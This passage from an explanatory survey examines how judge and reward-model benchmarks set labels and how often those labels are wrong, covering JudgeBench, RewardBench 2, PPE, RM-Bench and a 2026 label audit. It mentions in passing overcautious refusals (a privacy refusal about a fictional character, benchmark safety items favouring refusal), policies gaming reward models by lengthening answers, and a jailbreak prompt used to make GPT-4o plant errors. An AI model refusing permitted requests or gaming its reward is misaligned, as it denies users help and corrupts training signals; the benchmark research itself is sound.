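| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Tan and colleagues | 64.3% |
| o1-preview | Tan and colleagues | 75.4% |
| o3-mini, high effort | Tan and colleagues | 80.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Li and colleagues | 82.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Li and colleagues | 83.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | Li and colleagues | 88.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Li and colleagues | 91.7% |
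| GPT-6 Astra | Li and colleagues | 92.9% |

GPT-6 Astra leads GPT-5.6 Sol by only four pairs, so their order could easily be due to chance. GPT-6 Astra also judged 170 of the pairs that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote, this time seeing each pair once, and got 94.7 percent right.

Much of the progress comes from models getting better at answering the questions. Tan and colleagues had some of the judges solve the problems without seeing the two answers. GPT-4o solved 54.6 percent, close to its 56.6 percent as a judge, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.6 percent as a solver and 64.3 percent as a judge. The two scores differ more within each subject. In mathematics, GPT-4o judged 75 percent of the pairs correctly and solved 59 percent of the problems, while in coding it judged 60 percent correctly and solved 74 percent. The reason may be that a mistake in a calculation is easier to spot than a bug in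 a program.

Li and colleagues mainly study JEV, a cheap commercial judge that returns probabilities and writes no text. On RewardBench, JEV and GPT-6 Astra both scored 92.5 percent. On JudgeBench, with each pair shown once, JEV scored 78.6 percent and GPT-6 Astra scored 93.1, with a 28-point gap on the logic puzzles. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model they tested also did worse on JudgeBench, scoring 71.1 percent compared with 94.0 on RewardBench. A judge can often tell which chat reply is better just by reading the replies, but it usually has to solve a logic puzzle itself to know which solution is right.

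The best judges may be close to the limit of what the labels can measure. Shown each pair once, GPT-6 Astra contradicted 24 of the 350 labels. A member of the research team judged these 24 pairs again without seeing the labels or the verdicts. A language model gave a second judgment, and an author settled the cases where the two differed. The final human verdict supported the label on 5 pairs and GPT-6 Astra on 2. The other 17 had no clear winner, for example because both answers were acceptable.

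So only five of the model's apparent errors were clearly errors. But some of the 17 may just be too hard for a person to settle. The annotator also found no winner in two of the seven control pairs, on which GPT-6 Astra and JEV had both agreed with the label.

### A correct answer with bad reasoning, or a wrong key

Tan and colleagues call their labels objective in the sense that anyone who compares the final answers with the key will get the same result, but a correct final answer can still follow from bad reasoning. The prompt for the knowledge questions told GPT-4o to take its best guess if it couldn't determine the answer. With ten options, five blind guesses include the right letter at least once 41 percent of the time. The lucky guess then becomes the correct answer in a pair, even if its reasoning is as bad as the other's. GPT-4o could presumably do better than blind guessing on most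 questions, so the real share of lucky answers should be much lower, but checking final answers can't measure that share.

The same issue occurs in mathematics. *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) mentions a question that asks for the smallest positive integer missing from all the problem statements at a 2023 competition. GPT-5 correctly answered 22, although the prompt didn't include the competition papers. It may have memorized them during training.

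A judge can also score well without assessing the reasoning, by solving the problem itself and comparing its result with the two final answers. The prompt that has the judge give its own answer first makes this more likely. A high score on JudgeBench is therefore good evidence that a judge can identify correct results, but weaker evidence that it can detect a flawed argument. This limits the benchmark's usefulness to developers who want a judge that rewards sound reasoning.

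The answer key can also be wrong. If it marks the wrong option, the better answer becomes the rejected one. The second check can't catch this error, because GPT-4o-mini was given the same key and asked only whether the answer matched it. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) flagged 14 percent of the knowledge labels as suspect, but only 3 percent of the coding labels. They also list errors in MMLU-Pro's key among those that later benchmarks have inherited.

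### Omni-MATH-2: how an automatic checker fails

Multiple-choice letters are easy to compare, but an open-ended answer can be correct and still look different from the reference answer. Omni-MATH, a collection of 4,428 olympiad-level mathematics problems, comes with Omni-Judge, a model trained to decide whether the two are equivalent. Ballon and colleagues revised the collection in January 2026 as Omni-MATH-2. A mathematician reviewed all the problems twice, and the team edited 647 and set aside 247 that don't suit this kind of checking, such as requests for a proof or problems with a missing figure.

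The researchers then had Omni-Judge and a newer model, GPT-5 mini, check five models' answers to the remaining 4,181 problems. The two disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers, and two mathematicians examined 100 of these cases. Fourteen involved a faulty problem or reference answer. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4 percent of the rest.

This figure covers only the answers on which the two checkers disagreed, which were 8 percent of GPT-5's answers. The sample therefore implies that Omni-Judge was wrong on 6 to 7 percent of all GPT-5's answers, plus any on which both checkers were wrong. Its most common error was to treat equal expressions as different. In one case, it marked GPT-5's answer of $\tfrac{3+\sqrt{93}}{6}$ wrong, although this equals the reference answer of $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{\sqrt{93}}{6}$. A developer who built preference pairs with this checker would get some pairs in which both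 answers are correct but one is labelled as worse because it is written differently from the reference answer.

These errors affect some models more than others. With Omni-Judge as the checker, Kimi K2 Thinking ranked first with 87.0 percent, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.4 percent. With GPT-5 mini as the checker, Gemini ranked first with 89.9 percent, while Kimi's score barely changed, at 86.9 percent. The gap between Gemini's two scores grew from 3 points on the easiest quarter of the problems to 12 points on the hardest.

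Even a better checker can make mistakes when the reference answer is wrong. One problem asks for all pairs of positive integers (m, n) for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The reference answer lists four pairs, all with numbers no larger than 3. GPT-5 found infinitely many, including (9, 2), which works because 17 divides 85. GPT-5 mini followed its instructions to trust the reference answer and marked GPT-5's complete solution wrong. Omni-Judge accepted the solution, but only because it wrongly judged the two answers to be equivalent. In the sample of 100 disagreements, 11 involved a wrong or incomplete reference answer. The rate for the whole collection could be quite different, since the researchers didn't check the other reference answers.

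Dropping every answer on which two checkers disagree, as Tan and colleagues do, would remove most of Omni-Judge's mistakes, but not those that both checkers make. For 28 of the 61 problems that originally came with a figure, GPT-5 replied that it couldn't solve the problem without the missing information. Ballon and colleagues confirmed that the text alone was not enough. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies incorrect, and Omni-Judge marked 27 of them incorrect. If another model had guessed the reference answer to one of those 27 problems, both checkers would have marked the guess correct, and a judge trained on the resulting pair would have learned to prefer the guess to GPT-5's honest reply.

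## RewardBench 2: labels set by construction rules

Malik and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), released RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, in June 2025. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains. JudgeBench takes its labels from answer keys and tests that run code, but most chatbot requests have neither. RewardBench 2 instead uses a different rule in each domain to generate or sort the answers, and that rule decides which answer is right.

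### The first RewardBench

*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes the original RewardBench, which was assembled largely from existing tests. People checked the pairs, but often did not make the initial choice of the better answer. In 105 pairs, that choice was based on scores GPT-4 had given the answers for MT-Bench. In another 290, the answer from the stronger model was labeled better, such as GPT-4 Turbo's over one from the much weaker Alpaca 7B.

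Even when these labels are correct, the pairs can make a poor test. In the GPT-4 Turbo pairs, the chosen texts averaged 591 tokens and the rejected texts 167, so a reward model that scored texts only by length would do well. In the mathematics pairs, the chosen answer is a human reference solution and the rejected answer is a model's faulty attempt, so a reward model might tell them apart by style.

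Scores on the easy chat section of the original RewardBench were near the maximum from the start, with several models above 98 percent in 2024. Ai2 has since frozen the leaderboard, and a notice on its Hugging Face page warns that many top models were accidentally trained on contaminated data. Leading models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2. The two benchmarks rank 17 reward models trained by Malik and colleagues almost identically (a correlation of 0.97). The rankings agree less for other developers' models, which may mean that some of those models had become tuned to the old test.

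### A rule for each domain

About 70 percent of the new prompts are unpublished questions from WildChat, a project that collects chatbot conversations with the users' consent. Malik and colleagues checked the prompts against twenty common benchmarks to rule out overlap.

For the 475 factuality prompts, nine models wrote answers, sometimes under an instruction to include subtle errors. One answer about cricket invents a "bat-smacking bonus" for sixes in Test matches. GPT-4o sorted the answers into accurate and inaccurate, and the builders grouped one accurate answer with three inaccurate ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate of the four, and the builders dropped the roughly 30 percent of items on which the two models disagreed. Two models from different companies won't often make the same one-off mistake, but they can have learned the same false claim, and people only spot-checked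 the results.

The factuality labels also depend on how the question is asked. Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with all of these labels during construction, but scored only 73.3 percent in this domain when Malik and colleagues tested it on the finished benchmark. The test asked it to choose the best answer or rate each one from 1 to 10, rather than choose the most accurate. Claude may have given credit for other qualities, or given several answers the same rating.

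For 160 prompts, a program labels the answers by checking whether they follow a precise instruction. One prompt asks for the root meaning of "politics" with an emoji at the end of every sentence, and only the chosen answer complies. The program checks for emojis reliably but checks nothing else, so a bad answer that has them would beat a good one that doesn't. The builders therefore took all four answers from the same model and dropped instructions that spoil the text, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet. They also read every item to make sure the compliant answer wasn't otherwise worse. This is the hardest domain, and two-thirds of the 21 top models scored below 50 percent on it.

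The 183 mathematics prompts came from users, so they had no answer key. Eight models answered each prompt five times, and the most common result became the reference answer. A small Llama model then compared every answer with the reference. The most common result can be wrong, and different units or rounding make answers hard to compare, so the builders checked every item by hand. In one item, the rejected answers describe a triangle with angles of 27, 73 and 80 degrees as obtuse, and some give the false reason that 80 is greater than 90.

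Malik and colleagues set the 450 safety labels using rubrics adapted from CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a model should decline wholly or in part. GPT-4o applied the rubrics and people verified every item. The benchmark leaves out categories on which developers disagree, such as questions about subjective matters, but the labels still depend on values. In one item, the chosen answer refuses to explain how to build a tattoo gun at home because of the risk of infection, and MultiPref's raters split over choices between helping and refusing. Malik and colleagues describe each item as having one refusal and three answers that comply, so a reward model that always favoured refusals would do well. The first RewardBench guarded against this by including 250 harmless prompts that contain alarming words.

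For the 495 focus prompts, a language model slightly rewrites the user's question, and answers to the rewritten question become the rejected ones. For example, one user asks about the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, and the rejected answers discuss postwar diplomacy, environmental damage and American public opinion. The benchmark's builders checked the method but not every item. If a rewrite changes the question too little, the rejected answer may serve the user just as well as the chosen one. Such failures seem rare, since the best Skywork-Reward-V2 model picked the answer labelled as better 98.4 percent of the time.

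The last domain, ties, has 102 questions that the builders wrote by hand, with some help from AI models. Each has several right answers, and people verified which answers count as right. A borderline answer, such as "turquoise" as a colour of the rainbow, could still be hard to label.

### One right answer among four

Outside the ties domain, a reward model gets credit only if it scores the right answer above all three wrong ones. Random guessing gets 25 percent of these items right instead of 50, which leaves more room between a weak model and a strong one. A model that prefers the right answer to any single wrong one 90 percent of the time would get 73 percent of the items right if the three comparisons were independent. They aren't, so the drop should be smaller, but the stricter rule must account for part of the 20 points.

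Labels in this format are also harder to get right, because all three rejected answers have to be worse than the chosen one. If 2 percent of rejected answers were just as good as the chosen one, about 6 percent of the items would have more than one right answer. In a later audit, Land and Bikel flagged suspect labels in RewardBench 2.

Ties items get two tests. Let $c$ stand for the scores of the right answers and $w$ for those of the wrong ones. The tests are

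$$\min c > \max w \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min c - \max w \;>\; \max c - \min c.$$

The first requires every right answer to outscore every wrong one. The second requires the score gap between right and wrong answers to be larger than the spread among the right answers. The table applies both to the prompt "Name a color of the rainbow", with invented scores for three reward models.

| Answer | Model A | Model B | Model C |
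|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 6.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Green | 5.7 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Violet | 5.2 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Brown (wrong) | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Gap between right and wrong | 2.2 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Spread among right answers | 0.8 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Tests passed | both | first only | neither |

The ties score is a weighted combination of the two results. Model B never scores a wrong answer above a correct one. But a policy trained with it would gain four times as much by switching from green to red as by switching from brown to violet, so the policy might end up answering "red" every time.

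The benchmark score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, which can hide large differences between models. Malik and colleagues trained two reward models from the same starting model, one on Ai2's own preference pairs and the other on Skywork's. Their averages were close, at 63.5 and 66.7 percent, but the Ai2-trained model led by 74 to 63 on factuality and the Skywork-trained model led by 94 to 71 on focus.

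### Picking the best of sixteen answers

A good score is useful only if it predicts how well a reward model will perform in use. One use is best-of-N sampling, in which the policy generates N answers and the user gets the one that the reward model scores highest, with no further training of either model.

Malik and colleagues tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how well reward models choose answers on other benchmarks. Tulu 3 8B SFT, an Ai2 chat model trained to imitate good answers but not yet trained on preferences, wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, general knowledge and chat. Each of 113 reward models then picked one answer per prompt. The reward models' average results correlated with their RewardBench 2 scores at 0.87. Factuality was the most predictive domain, and scores in the mathematics domain predicted results in mathematics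 and coding especially well.

This correlation is high, but the test conditions made a high correlation more likely. The reward models ranged widely in quality, which makes any real relationship easier to see. The builders had also tried stronger policies, but found that so many of the 16 answers were correct that choosing among them made little difference.

### A high score and a poor teacher

Training a policy with a reward model is a harder test, because the policy changes in response to the scores. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks before PPO, and Ai2's DPO-trained version scored 60.3. The table shows six of the reward models. Its two result columns use different sets of benchmarks, so they can't be compared.

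| Reward model's starting point | Preference pairs | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, labels flipped | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

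The reward model with the highest benchmark score was the best at picking answers but nearly useless for PPO. All three reward models built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct did poorly in PPO, and changing the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy did not close the gap. Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model and the policy should share a lineage. The difference here was small, since Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the starting policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, come from the same Llama base model and differ only in later training. Reward models trained only on Skywork's pairs, whose prompts differ from those used in PPO, did somewhat better but still fell short.

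In a separate experiment, reward models ranked answers from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models did. A Llama-based reward model may score a Tulu policy's answers higher partly because they resemble Llama's, which could be one reason for the failure.

The benchmark separates ruined reward models from usable ones. Across all 17 reward models, RewardBench 2 scores correlate with PPO results at about 0.72. But the correlation falls to 0.21 without the worst reward model, one of three that the researchers deliberately trained on flipped labels. Without all three, it falls to −0.72, though the correlation with best-of-16 results is still 0.66. The negative figure comes from reward models that did not match the policy. Among the nine good ones that did match, benchmark scores ran from 50 to 69 but PPO results all fell between 59.5 and 60.7, so the benchmark would have been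 almost no help to a developer choosing among them. Other benchmarks, including the first RewardBench, had the same problem with these models.

### Preference Proxy Evaluations: asking people about the trained models

Eight months earlier, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had measured trained models directly in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), has two parts. One is 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. The other is 2,555 questions with checkable answers, each answered 32 times by a single model. To limit lucky guesses, the researchers discarded most questions that the model got right less than 10 percent of the time.

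To find out which scores matter, the researchers took nine popular reward models that did well on the first RewardBench. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. The answer each reward model scored highest became the chosen answer, and one of the 16, picked at random by rank, became the rejected one. The researchers trained nine copies of the policy on these pairs with DPO, put them on Chatbot Arena and collected 12,190 votes in six days.

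The untrained policy had an Arena score of 1178. Training with the best of the nine reward models, Athene-RM-70B, raised it to 1216. Some of the same researchers had worked on that model. Four of the others produced scores between 1172 and 1176, which is no measurable benefit. Scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with the voters' ranking. Accuracy on the PPE votes predicted that ranking best, with a correlation of 0.77. A reward model's accuracy in its weaker categories was a slightly better predictor than its average accuracy, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weak spot during training.

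With only nine reward models, the 95 percent confidence interval around 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and Frick and colleagues picked this measure after comparing many. The votes that tested the reward models and the votes that ranked the policies both came from Chatbot Arena, so a shared taste in style could contribute to the correlation. When the researchers adjusted the final ranking for style, the correlations with the human votes fell slightly, while those with the checkable questions stayed the same.

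PPE's result fits the findings of Malik and colleagues better than it first appears to. In Frick and colleagues' experiment, each reward model picks its favourite of 16 answers once, before training starts (best-of-16 selection), whereas in PPO the reward model keeps scoring new answers as the policy changes. Frick and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to PPO.

### Why similar accuracy can train very different policies

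Later studies mostly support the doubts about whether benchmark scores predict the results of reinforcement learning. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models of several sizes and found that a higher RewardBench score did not always lead to a better policy. The policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its reward by writing longer answers, while training with a 72-billion-parameter one kept answer lengths much more stable and gave the best chat results.

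*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested two AI judges on RewardBench 2, leaving out the ties domain and splitting each remaining item into three pairs. Qwen3-14B got 87.9 percent of the pairs right, and RRM-32B got 88.5 percent. Each judge then supplied the rewards for training a Qwen3-8B policy. The rewards rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

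The researchers' explanation is that a judge can be right for the wrong reason. In their example, a user is upset about a failed presentation, and a judge correctly prefers the kinder reply but praises it for its bullet points. A policy trained by that judge learns to write bullet points. Gemini 3 Pro compared the judges' reasons with reference reasons and found a mismatch in 20 percent of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts on RewardBench 2 and 37 percent of RRM-32B's. Across the judges the researchers tested, the trained policy's performance correlated at 0.38 with the judge's accuracy on RewardBench 2 and at 0.92 with the share of verdicts that had both the right label and the right reason.

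Much of that contrast comes from the one collapsed policy. For the other six judges, the correlations are 0.66 and 0.81, which are too close to tell apart with only six judges. Gemini also wrote the reference reasons for RewardBench 2 after seeing the labels, so where a label is wrong, the reference reason supports the wrong label.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four policies with 13 reward models that spanned a wide range of RewardBench 2 scores. Another reward model stood in for the true quality of the answers. Ranking accuracy correlated with the gain in quality at less than 0.4, and in some settings the correlation was negative. Their explanation starts from how reinforcement learning changes a policy. In a simplified setting with one prompt, each possible answer $y$ has a number $z_y$, and a higher number means a higher probability.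 Training changes it at the rate

$$\frac{dz_y}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big),$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the answer's current probability, $r(y)$ its reward and $\bar r$ the policy's average reward. Suppose the policy gives the best answer 1 percent of the time, a mediocre one 30 percent and bad ones 69 percent, with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is −0.44. The best answer's number then grows at a rate of 0.014 and the mediocre answer's at 0.37, about 26 times as fast. The policy settles on the mediocre answer and can stay there for a very long time.

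Now suppose a faulty reward model gives the mediocre answer −1 as well. The average falls to −0.98, the mediocre answer's number slowly shrinks, and only the best answer's number grows. The error helps, although a benchmark that compared the mediocre answer with a bad one would count it as a mistake. Other errors do little harm because the policy almost never gives the wrongly scored answer, or because that answer's reward is still below the average.

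Shang and colleagues used this to adjust ranking accuracy. Their version doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if every rejected answer scores below the policy's average reward, since training won't push the policy towards those answers. It predicted the training results better than plain accuracy in most cases, but only weakly. It also has to be computed separately for each policy, so a public leaderboard can't provide it.

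## The 2026 audit of labels in judge benchmarks

In 2026, Sander Land and Daniel Bikel of the AI company Writer published an audit of four benchmarks for judges and reward models: JudgeBench, RM-Bench and both versions of RewardBench. They flagged hundreds of labels as probably wrong or impossible to defend. A wrong label in a test set affects the score of every judge tested on it, unlike a wrong label in a training set, which is one example among many.

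### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose that a share e of a benchmark's labels is wrong at random, and that a judge picks the better answer in a share a of the pairs. The judge agrees with a label when both are right or both are wrong, so its measured accuracy is

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e.$$

With 10 percent of the labels wrong, a perfect judge scores 90 percent. Judges with true accuracies of 95 and 90 percent score 86 and 82 percent. They stay in the right order, but the gap between them shrinks from five points to four. A tester therefore needs about 1.6 times as many pairs to be equally sure which judge is better.

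The formula fails for a judge that has learned to reproduce the errors in the labels. If a judge agrees with 95 percent of the correct labels and 80 percent of the wrong ones, it scores 93.5 percent, more than a perfect judge would, although its true accuracy is only 87.5 percent. On this benchmark, no judge can score above 90 percent without agreeing with some wrong labels.

Researchers saw both effects in image recognition. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that an average of at least 3.3 percent of the labels in ten popular test sets were wrong. Removing the errors they found in ImageNet, a large photo collection, left the ranking of 34 models largely unchanged. But on the mislabelled photos alone, correcting the labels nearly reversed the ranking. The model that agreed best with the original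 labels fell to 29th, and ResNet-18, one of the smallest, rose from last to first. The larger models had apparently learned some of the labellers' habitual mistakes. Correctable errors made up only 2.9 percent of the photos, too few to affect the overall ranking. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that at 9 percent, ResNet-18 would have overtaken the larger ResNet-50.

### Finding labels that abler models reject

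If the best students in a class get an exam question wrong more often than the weakest ones, the answer key is probably wrong. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, quantifies this idea by estimating each student's ability and each question's properties from a table of right and wrong answers.

Land and Bikel used 114 models in place of the students. The models, which date from 2023 to 2026 and include six reward models, answered 20,986 items from the four preference benchmarks and three multiple-choice benchmarks. To keep the models reasonably independent, Land and Bikel left out any whose pattern of right and wrong answers closely matched another's.

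The auditors first set aside 1,822 items that couldn't help separate strong models from weak ones, mostly because every generative model gave the same answer. On 27 of these, every generative model disagreed with the label. The auditors read all 27 and judged 22 of the labels wrong and the other five a matter of taste.

Next they estimated each model's ability, θ, from 16,300 items on which better models did better, as one would expect. They scaled θ so that the average model has an ability of 0 and the standard deviation is 1. Then they fitted a curve to each item, giving the probability that a model of ability θ agrees with the label:

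$$P(\text{agree}) = c + (d-c)\,\sigma\big(s(\theta-b)\big).$$

The curve's four parameters are its floor c, its ceiling d, its steepness s, and the ability b at which it is halfway between c and d. The curve approaches c for very weak models and d for very strong ones. A difficult item with a correct label has a high b, but its d is still close to 1. If d is low, even the strongest models are unlikely to agree with the label.

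The fitted value of d was a poor guide by itself. It was above 0.999 for 12,357 items, so it couldn't rank them, and the fitting procedure sometimes reached a bad solution. The auditors therefore fitted each item twice, first with d forced to 1, so that agreement could only rise with ability or stay flat, and then with d forced to 0, so that it could only fall or stay flat. An item is suspect if the second curve fits the models' answers better.

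One RM-Bench item asks for a JavaScript function that counts the even and odd palindromes up to n and returns both counts. The answer labelled as better ends with `return (evenCount, oddCount)`, which in JavaScript returns only the second count. The rejected answer returns both. A strong programmer should notice the error, but a weak one may miss it. The table illustrates the comparison with invented agreement rates for three equal-sized groups of models.

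| Models | Ability θ | Agree with the label | Best rising curve | Best falling curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | −1 | 70% | 40% | 70% |
| Average | 0 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Strong | 1 | 10% | 40% | 10% |

The rising curve can't follow a downward trend, so its best fit is flat at 40 percent. The falling curve fits exactly, with c = 0.8, s = 1.95 and b = 0. For each curve, the auditors take the logarithm of the probability it gives to each model's actual response, and average over the models. The average is −0.67 for the rising curve and −0.54 for the falling one, and the item's score is the difference, about 0.14. Any score above zero makes an item suspect. The real JavaScript item scored 0.385, so the falling curve made each model's response about one and a half times as probable as the rising curve did, on average.

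### How far to trust the flags

In total, 874 items scored above zero. To check them, Land and Bikel gave GPT-5.4 each item with up to three models' arguments for the label and up to three for the strongest alternative, and had it classify the label as correct, wrong or subjective. Among the 200 most suspicious items, excluding those it judged subjective, it judged 95 percent of the labels wrong. It judged 81 percent of the 874 labels wrong or subjective, compared with 3 percent of the rest. But there are more than 18,000 other items, so that 3 percent is about 500 more labels. The method therefore finds only a little more than half of the labels that GPT-5.4 judges wrong or subjective.

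Ranking the items by how many of the ten strongest models reject the label is much simpler and works nearly as well, with 91.5 percent precision in the top 200. Most of the information is in these models' disagreement with the label, and the curves add a small improvement.

This makes the choice of GPT-5.4 as arbiter a serious weakness, because GPT-5.4 is a strong model too. It was also one of the 114 on the panel, but removing it hardly changed the ranking of the items, so its own answers didn't create the result. Still, if strong models share a bias, GPT-5.4 probably has it as well, and the 95 percent partly measures how much strong models agree.

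Apart from the expert questions discussed below, the auditors themselves read every item with a score above 0.05, more than 500 in all. They found that GPT-5.4 caught many real errors but sometimes defended a label where "subjective" would have been the better verdict. Many of the errors they describe, such as the one in the JavaScript item, can also be checked without relying on taste. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) had used response patterns in a related way to flag questions in nine benchmarks, and expert reviewers confirmed up to 84 percent of the flags. That figure is a best case, but it doesn't depend on a model for the final judgment.

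The evidence from JudgeBench is less favourable, because people who re-examined the labels that GPT-6 Astra had contradicted mostly found no clear winner. When strong models reject a label, the reason may often be that neither response can be shown to be better, rather than that the label is wrong.

Strong models can also make the same mistake on a question that does have a right answer. GPQA Diamond, one of the multiple-choice collections, allows a rough test of this. Experts wrote its questions, and two other experts had to answer each one correctly, so the auditors assumed that all its labels were right. The method still flagged 6 of the 165 questions, or 4 percent. On these, weak models answer almost at random while strong ones converge on a tempting wrong option. This produces the same falling curve as a wrong label, so Land and Bikel recommend treating the flagged items as a list for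 review. If 4 percent of the labels in a subset of hard questions are flagged, all the flags could be false alarms, but that is unlikely in the subsets with much higher shares.

### Where the suspect labels are

| Subset | Basis of the label | Suspect labels |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Chat-Hard | Errors added to the rejected answer | 32% |
| RewardBench 2 Precise IF | Program that checks one instruction | 21% |
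| JudgeBench Knowledge | Answer key | 14% |
| RewardBench Chat | Mostly which model wrote the answer | 13% |
| RM-Bench Code-Hard | Tests that run the code | 12% |
| RewardBench 2 Factuality | Agreement between two models | 10% |
| RewardBench 2 Focus | Answers to a reworded question | 10% |
| RewardBench Safety | Refusals, checked by people | 4% |
| RM-Bench Math-Hard | Answer key | 3% |
| RewardBench Reasoning | Known bugs and human-checked solutions | under 1% |

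The type of label is a poor guide to its reliability. JudgeBench Knowledge and RM-Bench's mathematics items both take their labels from answer keys, but JudgeBench Knowledge's key is much less reliable. RM-Bench and RewardBench both take programming problems from HumanEvalPack. RewardBench pairs a correct program with a copy that contains a known bug. RM-Bench uses two programs written by GPT-4o and relies on tests to find the faulty one, so a bug that the tests miss can end up in the chosen answer, as happened with the JavaScript item.

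About 10 percent of the audited RewardBench 2 items are suspect, close to the error rate in the opening example. The suspect items are unevenly spread, which can distort comparisons between models with different strengths, as *HLE-Verified* (2026) notes in its revision of another benchmark. In Precise IF, where answers must follow an exact instruction, a perfect judge would score only 79 percent if every suspect label were wrong. But most leading models score below 50 percent there, so wrong labels can't be the main reason.

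### RM-Bench and the one-sentence recipe

*RM-Bench* accounts for 596 of the 874 suspect items. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) built it to test whether reward models notice small errors and ignore style. For the chat part, they had GPT-4o write a correct answer to each question, then used a jailbreak prompt, which gets a model to do things it would normally avoid, to make it add a factual error to the answer. In one example, the correct version says Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the faulty version changes this to entanglement. People checked that the first answer was accurate and that the second contained an error.

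GPT-4o had written both answers at length and with formatting. It then produced two more versions of each, one in plain text and one shortened to a summary. Three versions of the chosen answer and three of the rejected one give nine pairings. The "normal" pairings match answers in the same style. In the "hard" ones, the rejected answer has the more elaborate style, so a reward model that scores long, formatted answers higher will get them wrong. In 2024 the reward model with the highest overall score on RM-Bench got 46.6 percent of the hard pairings right, below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

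A concise chat answer has about 40 tokens, and in the hard pairings the rejected answer has 400 to 500. One sentence is enough to say what Schrödinger's cat illustrates, but not to give a recipe or write a program. When a user asks for a program that finds the common elements of two arrays, the chosen answer restates the task in one sentence and contains no code, while the rejected answer contains a working program. For a question about making escargot, the chosen answer summarises the recipe in a sentence, and the rejected one lists ingredients, measurements, oven temperature and baking time. People checked for factual errors before the rewriting, and even a useless summary can pass such a check.

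The inserted error can also be too small to matter. In a pair about the Indonesian dish opor ayam, the rejected answer calls the dish a soup instead of a curry. But its recipe is complete and more authentic, while the chosen answer's recipe breaks off halfway.

Some of these labels are correct by RM-Bench's own standard, because the benchmark is meant to reward the answer without the planted error. The audit's generative models had different instructions, which were to prioritise "instruction-following, helpfulness, accuracy, level of detail, and harmlessness", so part of the 32 percent comes from a difference in criteria. But a developer who uses RM-Bench to choose a reward model for a chatbot probably doesn't want one that scores a sentence about a program above the program itself. The mathematics summaries keep much more of the working, averaging about 320 tokens, so the hard scores there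 are a better measure of resistance to style.

### Other rules, copied errors and open questions

The most common cause of wrong labels that Land and Bikel identify is a mechanical rule that ignores which answer is better overall, as in RM-Bench's summaries. The original RewardBench has other examples. Asked about business etiquette in Japan, one model wrote that women are expected to take the lead in meetings, which is the opposite of the actual custom. GPT-4 had given this longer answer the higher mark, so it became the chosen answer. In another pair, a user asks why 3D prints come loose from the printing surface. The chosen answer offers vague advice, such as using a smooth surface. The rejected answer gives specific remedies, but the rule labeled it worse because a model had written it for a slightly different question. In a JudgeBench coding pair, the rejected program uses a faster method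 than the chosen one and failed only because the testing system didn't have a library it needs.

Other errors come from older datasets. One question in GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, asks how many apples two neighbours eat in 30 days if each eats four a day. The correct answer is 240, but the reference answer is 150, and the multiple-choice version doesn't offer 240.

Converting a dataset can also introduce errors. In one textbook problem, a hawk drops its prey, and the correct distance the prey travels along its curved path is 209.1 metres. MMLU-Pro turned the problem into a question with ten options and marked 198.7 as correct. JudgeBench then paired an answer of 198.7 with one of 202.7 and labelled 198.7 as the better answer, although both are wrong and 202.7 is closer. RM-Bench can multiply such errors, because one wrong initial label affects all nine pairings.

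The remaining items have no single best answer. A multiple-choice question about polar coordinates lists the same correct answer twice, once with an extra space. In one RM-Bench pair, the two answers contain identical Rust code. In another, the user asks where to find the tax records of Princess Mononoke, a character in an animated film, and both answers refuse on privacy grounds without mentioning that she is fictional. Pairs like these do little damage in a large training set, where arbitrary labels tend to cancel out. In a benchmark, each one arbitrarily adds a point to some judges' scores and not to others'. These pairs mostly have low suspicion scores, which explains much of the drop in precision further down the list.

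### The Skywork-Reward-V2 anomaly

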